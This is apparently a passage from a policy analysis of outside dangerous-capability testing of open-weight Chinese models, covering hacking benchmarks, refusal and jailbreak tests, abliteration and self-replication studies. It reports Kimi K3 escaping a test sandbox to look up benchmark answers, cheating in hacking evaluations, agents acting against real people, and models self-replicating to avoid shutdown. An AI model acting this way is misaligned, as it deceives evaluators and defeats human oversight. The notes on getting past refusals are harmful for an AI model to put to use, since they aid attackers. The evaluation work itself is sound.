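V4 Pro's hacking score is a poor guide to how well the other three models can hack, because models that perform almost equally well in science and mathematics can differ widely in hacking, as V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 do.

CAISI may have measured some of the three, though its tables of results include none of them. Its report on V4 Pro does not name all 35 models in its analysis, and in July CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at release, which would be hard to say without some idea of how K2.6 performed. Scores could also appear in university benchmarks and competitors' studies, as they did for Llama 3.1 and the original Kimi K2.

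The lack of autonomy tests is the most striking gap, because the developers advertised long unsupervised work. Z.ai says that GLM-5.1 can work independently for up to eight hours in a single run. Moonshot AI says that K2.6 worked on speeding up a program for more than 12 hours and 4,000 tool calls, and that an agent based on K2.6 monitored the company's systems and responded to incidents for five days. Only a test with human timings, like METR's, could show how hard these tasks were, so the durations are not time horizons. As of August, METR's log included none of the four April models.

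MiniMax made the claim most relevant to AI research. It said M2.7 had improved the software through which another model wrote programs, working for more than 100 rounds with no human involved. In each round, M2.7 analyzed failures, changed the code, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests improved by 30%. In 22 machine-learning competitions, M2.7 earned medals at an average rate of 66.6%, compared with 75.7% for Opus 4.6. Rewriting the software around a model is much easier than training a better model, and the internal tests are private, so outsiders can't tell how impressive the improvement was. But if the competition results hold up, a model that anyone can download was not far behind one of the best closed models at work that governments and safety researchers watch closely.

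The developers' announcements provide little of the missing information. Moonshot's table for K2.6 has 33 rows of results, none of which measures hacking or knowledge relevant to weapons. Outside testers also had little time to test a model before a newer one replaced it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, ten weeks after GLM-5.1, and the American and British institutes tested GLM-5.2 instead.

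## GLM-5.2 in June and July 2026

Z.ai replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. About five weeks later, CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Irregular each published a test of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. All three put it close to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and the two that tried it on long attacks found it weaker there. None measured whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

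### Two dates for one report

Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from June 13, according to Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on June 16, according to NVIDIA, and CAISI treats that date as the release.

According to its web page, CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8, 22 days (3.1 weeks) after the weights came out, and released it on July 17, 31 days (4.4 weeks) after. The report's cover is dated July 8, but its background section gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI can't have finished the document before then.

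| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First access, June 13 | Completion, July 8 | 3.6 |
| First access, June 13 | Publication, July 17 | 4.9 |
| Weight release, June 16 | Completion, July 8 | 3.1 |
| Weight release, June 16 | Publication, July 17 | 4.4 |

The delay was 4.9 weeks by the standard measure, from first access to publication. It would be 3.1 weeks if both dates were taken from the report itself.

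Security companies tested the model sooner. On June 25, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by Graphistry and Semgrep. It also described hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. In Graphistry's test of security investigation, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep tested detection of one type of website flaw, in which a site fails to check whether users are entitled to the records they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%.

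Neither company had the model attack anything, so these tests fall just outside the definition of a serious test. But attackers also look for flaws, and if Semgrep's test counted, the lag for hacking would be less than two weeks.

### ExploitBench

The harder of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), came from a university. It contains 41 recent bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each bug, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the bug, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. This is roughly the position of an attacker who studies a security update to target people who haven't installed it. The work is difficult and valuable enough that Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs.

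Most earlier tests of this kind record only success or failure, and many count a crash as success. *ExploitBench* awards up to 16 flags per bug, in five tiers. A model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the bug, control memory inside the sandbox that isolates V8, control memory outside it, and finally run code of its own choosing. A program checks each step. To test whether a model can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number at a new address and checks that the exploit returns it, so the model can't pass by printing a plausible answer.

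The original study, dated May 15, 2026, also fills a gap in the record of the April releases because its nine models included GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The table shows on how many of the 41 bugs each selected model reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Memory inside the sandbox | Memory outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
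| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a serious outside test of hacking. It came 5.4 weeks after first access to GLM-5.1, about 3.5 weeks after Kimi K2.6 and 8.3 weeks after M2.7. All four April flagships had therefore had a serious outside hacking test by mid-May, and the government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro was unusual only in its speed. The results for the other three were fairly reassuring, because the models could often reproduce a known bug but almost never turned it into a tool for an attack.

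### CAISI's hacking scores

CAISI rebuilt *ExploitBench* in its own software and reported the percentage of flags each model captured. Its other benchmark was CTF-Archive, the 285 competition problems it had used to test V4 Pro.

| Model | *ExploitBench* | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
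| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% is about 3.4 flags per bug if all 16 apply, compared with 9.2 for Mythos Preview. Five of the 16 flags are for reaching and triggering a bug, so a model that crashed V8 every time and did nothing else would score about 31%. GLM-5.2's average could include a few bugs on which it got much further, but on most it was probably near the bottom of the 16-flag ladder.

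CAISI gave each model 300 messages per bug, as the original study had, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Longer runs can make a large difference. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two other open-weight models up to 2,000 turns, told them to keep going when they gave up, and had them summarize their work when their context windows filled up. DeepSeek's V4 Flash rose from 3.07 flags per bug to 4.90, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 3.02 to 5.39.

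Some of that gain came from the prompts to continue, which CAISI also used, but extra turns soon added less. V4 Flash gained 1.57 flags per bug between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Better summaries helped further. The models had often noted that a step was impossible when they had only failed at it, and they gave up sooner after reading these notes. Kang and colleagues had MiMo record such conclusions as unproven and start afresh when it kept stopping. On an easier subset of 21 bugs, that raised its score from 53.3% to 67.0%, above the 58.6% that GPT-5.5 had reached in 300 turns. GLM-5.2 was not in the study, but its score of 21.4% is best read as a minimum.

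Scores on CAISI's own mathematics tests also depended on the set-up. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI does not describe any comparable tuning for its hacking tests.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, similar to that of Opus 4.6. It based that comparison only on hacking tests, including older ones, so GLM-5.2's strength in mathematics could not inflate the result. Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on CTF-Archive in the spring, seven points more than GLM-5.2, but each score had a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

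For marginal risk, the comparison with V4 Pro matters most. GLM-5.2 had a modest lead of about seven points on CTF-Archive, where V4 Pro's score was partly estimated. V4 Pro's result on *ExploitBench* is missing, and it would have been more useful than any of the closed models' scores.

Z.ai published no results for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. According to eWeek, the GLM-5.2 model card reports coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro, on which the model scored 62.1%. Outside testers were therefore the only public source of information on what the model could do for an attacker.

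### Hijacking and refusals

CAISI also tested whether hostile instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents could make GLM-5.2 abandon its user's task. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. That second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. GLM-5.2 did clearly better than the DeepSeek models CAISI had tested in 2025, though resistance to these attacks has little bearing on misuse.

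The refusal tests do concern misuse. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused to develop an exploit in ten *ExploitBench* tasks, which stated no malicious purpose.

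An attacker therefore only has to avoid stating a criminal purpose. The forum posts described by Axios suggest that some attackers already knew this, since users reported that saying they wanted to protect their own company was enough. Requests for exploits are also hard to police because legitimate security testers make the same requests.

### What the biology test measured

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and scored whether it answered and how much relevant detail its answers contained. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones and in more detail. CAISI states that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy."

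That makes it a safeguard test. A model that answered every question with a confident, detailed but wrong laboratory procedure would get a worse safety score than one that knew the right procedure and refused to give it. Yet the wrong procedure would not work, and anyone who trained away the second model's refusals would have a competent assistant.

The detail score comes closer to measuring ability, because CAISI counted keywords specific to each question, and using them takes some knowledge of the subject. But an answer can contain all the right terms and still have the wrong quantities or the steps in the wrong order. CAISI also did not compare the answers with what a web search would provide.

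GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, about the same as Opus 4.8's 90.9%. As with K2 Thinking, CAISI reported no test of whether that general knowledge extended to weapons, so the lag for biology is undefined.

### What removing the refusals might change

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place, and says the results measure how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone. Anyone with the weights can also edit them to suppress the refusals. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress that pattern.

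This probably matters little for hacking, because the model already helped with every exploit task, but it matters a good deal for biology, where the model withheld answers. CAISI's results don't show what those answers would have said or whether they would have been correct. They also don't show whether editing the weights would damage GLM-5.2's other abilities, as crude changes sometimes do. A determined group could also train the model on specialist material, which might add new knowledge as well as unlock what it already has. A test of the released version covers most of what outsiders can get from a closed model, but it doesn't cover what they can get from an open-weight model by modifying it.

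### UK AISI's first public comparison

AISI's analysis covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its position in the institute's list of posts dates it between July 7 and July 21, and it mentions Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16. It therefore appeared 4.3 to 5 weeks after the release of GLM-5.2's weights and about 12 weeks after the release of V4 Pro's. AISI's test of V4 Pro came later than CAISI's, but it was less hurried and included a complete set of hacking results.

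The institute used its 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and the simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones." The model starts with a foothold on the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. UK AISI ran each model ten times and let it process up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit for one attempt at a narrow task.

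| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| "The Last Ones" | As far as Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Behind Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

From these results, the institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its unpublished tests of 2025. The four-month figure is better supported. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty, and the closest matches stayed the same when the institute ran its full set of 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens. The seven-month figure comes from tests on a few simulated networks, and UK AISI itself treats it as weaker evidence. V4 Pro's position is also less certain than the table suggests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark reads the institute's chart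 as placing it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

The estimate gives the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched and is not a forecast. Closed models had improved sharply since those were released. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were nearly finishing the whole attack on average. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump of April 2026.

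The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the institute thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again.

Cost may matter as much as ability. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as much as with V4 Pro. The institute also compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

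| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4 Pro. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 90%

A low price can therefore make up for a lot of unreliability, but not for a complete lack of skill. In a defended network, 44 failures would probably set off an alarm. The prices are those advertised by the developers. UK AISI used other hosts, and an attacker using private machines would pay for the hardware instead.

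### How far the testers agreed

CAISI and UK AISI used different hacking tasks but reached the same main result, that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and therefore about four months behind. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), published on July 16, placed it in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. The report has no table of scores, so readers cannot check the comparison. If it counts as a serious test, it was the first by one day, 4.7 weeks after first access. With three sets of tasks, a single odd benchmark is unlikely to explain the result. The tests could still share a weakness, since CAISI used a simple standard agent and UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models.

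The American and British accounts differ less than they seem to, because the two agencies were making different comparisons. CAISI was comparing Chinese models with American ones, and it stresses that GLM-5.2 lags behind the American frontier. UK AISI stresses that the gap is narrowing between models that anyone can download and models that a company controls. The British comparison is more useful to defenders.

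UK AISI and Irregular add most on long attacks, which CAISI did not test. UK AISI could not tell why GLM-5.2 stalled, but Irregular's results suggest that the model lost track of the operation. It handled difficult techniques in self-contained tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, often completing an early stage and then failing to build on it. If that is right, GLM-5.2 was more dangerous in the hands of a competent person, who could supply the missing plan, than alone. Better software around the model might also supply part of the plan, as the longer *ExploitBench* runs suggest.

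A CAISI hacking assessment on September 17 covered GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Because the index differs from UK AISI's tests, the gap may not have widened, but the result gives no sign that it kept narrowing.

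## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, July to December 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability on July 23, one week after the model became available and four days before the weights were due. It was the first government test of a Chinese model to be published while the developer could still keep the weights private. Moonshot went ahead and released them. On October 23 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it says is far better at hacking than K3. As of December 5, no outside test of K3.1 Pro's dangerous abilities is known.

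### A result four days before the weights

Outside testing of K3 came about four days before the planned weight release (a lag of −0.6 weeks), so Moonshot could still have postponed the release, retrained the model, or permanently limited access to an interface.

The test had little chance of changing Moonshot's plans. The company had one full working day to respond between Thursday, July 23, and Monday, July 27. It had already announced the release date, and neither institute had any authority over a company in Beijing. The institutes named no level of hacking ability at which they would advise against release. Their main finding, that K3 performed "significantly below" the latest American models, was if anything a reason to go ahead.

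A worse result might have had more effect. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before it published that model's weights, so it was willing to weaken a model for safety. It is unknown whether the July test influenced that decision. But retraining takes longer than a weekend, and even the full 11 days between first access and the planned release would barely have covered one METR evaluation. A test like this could inform a release decision only if the developer gave testers access earlier or published the weights later.

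*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights as promised, under a restrictive license. According to TechInformed, anyone may use, modify and distribute the model, but some businesses selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. This requirement won't stop a criminal who has the files, but it could reduce the number of companies that host K3, and small outside testers depend on those companies.

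### What K3 could do

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on two tests that the institutes had also used on GLM-5.2: *ExploitBench*, which contains 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and "The Last Ones," UK AISI's simulated corporate network. The more precise *ExploitBench* scores come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

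| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExploitBench* score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Bugs on which the model ran its own code, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones," of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's *ExploitBench* score comes to about 5.2 of the 16 flags per bug, roughly what a model would get for crashing the engine every time and doing nothing else.

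The institutes did not name the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. These were probably newer than GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, for which CAISI had reported scores of 40.7% and 57.2% six days earlier. K3 scored far below the leading models but only about eight points below GPT-5.5, which was three months older. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness may come from distillation, or training a model on another model's output.

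Reaching step 17 of 32 in the simulated network attack is probably less than half the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes mention only closed models as having done this before, so K3 was apparently the first open-weight model to do it in their published tests. Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to do it, in April.

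K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Even at a 10% success rate, an attacker making seven independent attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once against an undefended network like this one.

UK AISI and CAISI led with the comparison with the newest American models, and Shen's article presented the result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. Compared with GLM-5.2, which was already free to download, K3 was modestly better at writing exploits and improved more at long attacks, GLM-5.2's main weakness.

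As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safeguards, so the scores exaggerate how much more help an ordinary criminal could get from the public versions than from K3. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### What the joint test left out

The test covered only hacking, with one benchmark and one simulated network. The institutes say K3's hosting set-up limited them to a selective set of tests, but they do not explain the problem. CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it could not do this with K3 before the weights were released. UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks may have been left out to avoid sending private tasks to someone else's servers, although the simulated network is also private.

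CAISI's combined hacking score for K3 is less certain than its scores for other models because it comes from *ExploitBench* alone, while the others draw on tasks from several areas of hacking. A model that is weak at browser exploits but good at attacking websites, for example, would get too low a score if tested only on *ExploitBench*.

Without the weights, the institutes also could not test modified versions of K3, which is one reason a follow-up would have been useful.

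Cheating is another possible source of error. On July 21, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, so K3 may be prone to cheating. The joint assessment describes no check for cheating, and any that went undetected would have inflated K3's scores.

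The American defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton may also have tested K3's hacking. It had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that 17 got in and one completed every stage of the attack. K3 may have been among those 18 or among the newer models the company added later. Booz Allen scored the models using the network's logs, which is a sound method. But it sells cyber services to the US government, and it argues in the report that the government should quickly expand its own use of AI for attack and defense.

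### The promised follow-up, biology and autonomy

AISI had promised to test K3 once the weights were public. By November 25, about 17 weeks after the planned weight release, AISI had listed no such test among its posts. The institutes updated the joint assessment on August 12, but it still describes the weight release as planned and the tests as preliminary, so the update was not the promised follow-up.

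In the meantime, AI agents in a routine UK AISI hacking evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and the institute then tightened the security of its tests. This may have delayed work on K3, or the institute may have prioritized newer models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and may have included K3 for comparison.

Competitors tested K3's knowledge of biology sooner. Meta's comparison of Muse Glimmer with K3 counts as an outside test because Meta did not build K3. If Meta published the results when it released Glimmer on August 10, they appeared 3.6 weeks after first access to K3 and about two weeks after the planned release of its weights. K3 scored about 60% on practical questions about human pathogens in both Meta's test and Reflection AI's November tests.

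Both companies stood to benefit from a high score for K3, which made their own models look less dangerous, but their separate results agree. The score shows that K3 knows a lot about laboratory work with pathogens, but not that it could guide a novice through an experiment.

No known measurement of K3's autonomy is comparable to a time horizon. METR's log had no time horizon for K3 as of August 13, though the nonprofit's November study of AI research ability could include the model. Performance on the simulated network is some evidence of autonomy because the attack is long, but a model could fail there for lack of hacking skill and still do well at other long tasks. The sandbox escape in August is a reason to measure K3's autonomy but can't replace that measurement.

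### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Moonshot's own exploit test

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

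Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro improved a simulation of a walking human over 167 rounds, diagnosing problems and revising the program that controlled the figure. The figure collapsed within seconds at first and walked for 11.2 seconds by the end. Moonshot chose this example, but the same persistence would also help with a long attack.

Moonshot tried to limit that use by removing hacking-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." It may also have had in mind the export controls China had proposed a week earlier, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

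To measure the effect, Moonshot ran an in-house test of how well the released model and a version trained without the cuts could exploit real software flaws. Constantin reports scores for both, as well as for K3 and an open-weight model from DeepSeek. All four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 21, which suggests that the test had only 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Successes, if there were 21 tasks |
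|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If so, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the reassuring parts of the July assessment do not apply to it.

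The effect may be small partly because K3.1 Pro is built on K3. Moonshot could leave hacking material out of the new training, but the model would still retain what K3 had already learned. Training on general coding probably also helps with exploits, since both require a detailed understanding of how programs fail.

Others may be able to undo the cuts with further training. In October, UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had left hazardous data out of the initial training. AISI found that leaving out the data was effective and selective, but that the effect did not necessarily survive further training by users. The same may not be true of hacking, but instructional material on hacking is easy to find, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try training K3.1 Pro on it.

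Moonshot's aim is also less strict than it sounds. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, a developer could meet it with an open-weight model just behind the best closed model. The comparison with V4.1-Flash is a better argument for release, because it suggests that attackers could already download a model at least as capable. But that comparison also comes from Moonshot, and a gap of one task in 21 would mean little.

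Moonshot has not published its in-house test, so outsiders can't check how hard the tasks were or how the company ran them. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, commends the company for its frankness but notes that the announcement is a launch post rather than a technical report. Outsiders have since been able to test the released weights, but they still can't repeat the most important comparison for judging the cuts because Moonshot did not release the other version.

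### Epoch AI's estimate of the hacking gap

Epoch AI published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Epoch used the Cyber ECI, a version of its general capabilities index that draws on cybersecurity tests. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and checked when the best closed models had scored about the same.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. By October the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The spring models are only a few points apart, so an error of two or three points in GLM-5.3's score could move the estimate by a month or more.

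Barry appears to count back from October, whereas UK AISI compared the release dates of similar models to get its estimate of four to seven months. GLM-5.3 was out by September 17, when CAISI's assessment of it appeared. UK AISI's method would therefore shorten Epoch's gap by at least a month, to no more than about five to six months, which is within UK AISI's range.

It is also hard to tell from an index score how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more concrete result from October 29. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier could therefore already do work clearly useful to criminals.

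None of this measures K3.1 Pro, which came out a week after the estimate. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. That is a poor guide to its hacking ability, because Moonshot tried to reduce it without reducing general ability. The gap in hacking could be about the same, or larger if Moonshot's attempt worked better than its own test suggests.

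### Six weeks without an outside test

Neither UK AISI nor Epoch AI had listed a hazard test of K3.1 Pro by late November. By December 5, the model had been available for 6.1 weeks and its weights for 4.4. That is longer than outsiders took to publish hacking tests of K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 or K3, though only slightly longer for the first two. CAISI may have tested the model without publishing the results, since it had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November.

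Outsiders could check Moonshot's main claim by running K3.1 Pro on *ExploitBench*, which is public and for which the institutes have already published K3's score. They would not need the company's private test or the unreleased version. If K3.1 Pro scored far above 32% and began to run its own code, it would be much more dangerous than K3 despite Moonshot's cuts.

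## Tests of Chinese models by Chinese institutions

Chinese institutions also test Chinese models for dangerous abilities. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a test of self-replication in December 2024, two months before METR's first report on a DeepSeek model. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a broad risk report in July 2025. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, began regular comparisons of models in November 2025 and published a detailed test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro a year later. Much of this work covers biology and chemistry, where CAISI and UK AISI have published no ability scores for the Chinese models discussed so far.

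### Fudan's self-replication experiments

A model replicates itself if it copies its own files and gets the copy running without human help. The ability matters because stopping one copy does little if others are running elsewhere.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that two AI systems could replicate themselves, one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They could also replicate to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of copies. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* extended the experiment to 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. More capable models generally did better.

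The second study meets the definition of a serious outside test for at least one component of autonomy, because its task distinguished between the models. It is doubtful that the first study does, since it names only two systems and both succeeded. But the first study was early. Fudan published its result for Qwen2.5-72B between 10 and 15 weeks after Alibaba released the model, while METR took 40 weeks.

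Other testers' results are much less alarming. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had assessed their own models and rated the risk of self-replication as minimal. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills involved in replication separately. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told.

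Fudan says that it followed the companies' evaluation protocol, and that an easier test therefore should not explain the difference. This is reasonable, because a model that fails a task can succeed when the software around it changes, as METR found with DeepSeek-V3, and the companies may not have brought out everything their models could do.

It does not address the evidence from RepliBench or a later result from China. In November 2026, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had only limited ability to replicate itself. V4 Pro is far more capable than Qwen2.5-72B, so it should have been able to do Fudan's task easily. The most likely explanation is that the tests differ in difficulty. Starting a second copy on a computer that already holds the model's files takes a few steps of ordinary programming. Renting a machine, moving the files there and avoiding detection is much harder, and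 Fudan's warning about an "uncontrolled population of AIs" depends on models being able to do this harder task.

The experiments are still more relevant to open-weight models than to closed ones, because an open-weight model can download its own weights without first having to steal them from its developer.

### Comparisons across many models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered seven areas in its first version: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. The laboratory set two thresholds, a "yellow line" and a "red line." Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model normally and monitor it. Between the two lines, it should add protections and limit deployment, and above the red line it should suspend development. Unlike a ranking, these thresholds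 can be used to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but that judgment is reliable only if the thresholds are well chosen.

The July 2025 version is probably a serious outside test in biology and chemistry. The next version, released in February 2026, dropped biology and chemistry and covered five other areas. A model released just after the July version would have waited about 30 weeks for a test in those five areas, and longer for one in biology.

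Concordia AI publishes more often. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It relies on existing benchmarks. These are some of the results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025:

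| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge of hacking | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking competition problems | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning | Planning cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
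| LAB-Bench, sequences | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, humans 79 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

The hacking and biology scores barely meet this report's definition of a serious outside test. SOSBench-Bio measures safeguards. MASK measures whether a model lies. Concordia treats lying as an early warning of loss of control, but MASK does not measure how well a model can work on its own.

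The platform also gives each model a Risk Index, which reflects both its abilities and its safeguards. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices, although they included some of the most capable models. Counting safeguards makes sense for closed models, but users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its ability scores are a better guide to the danger than its index.

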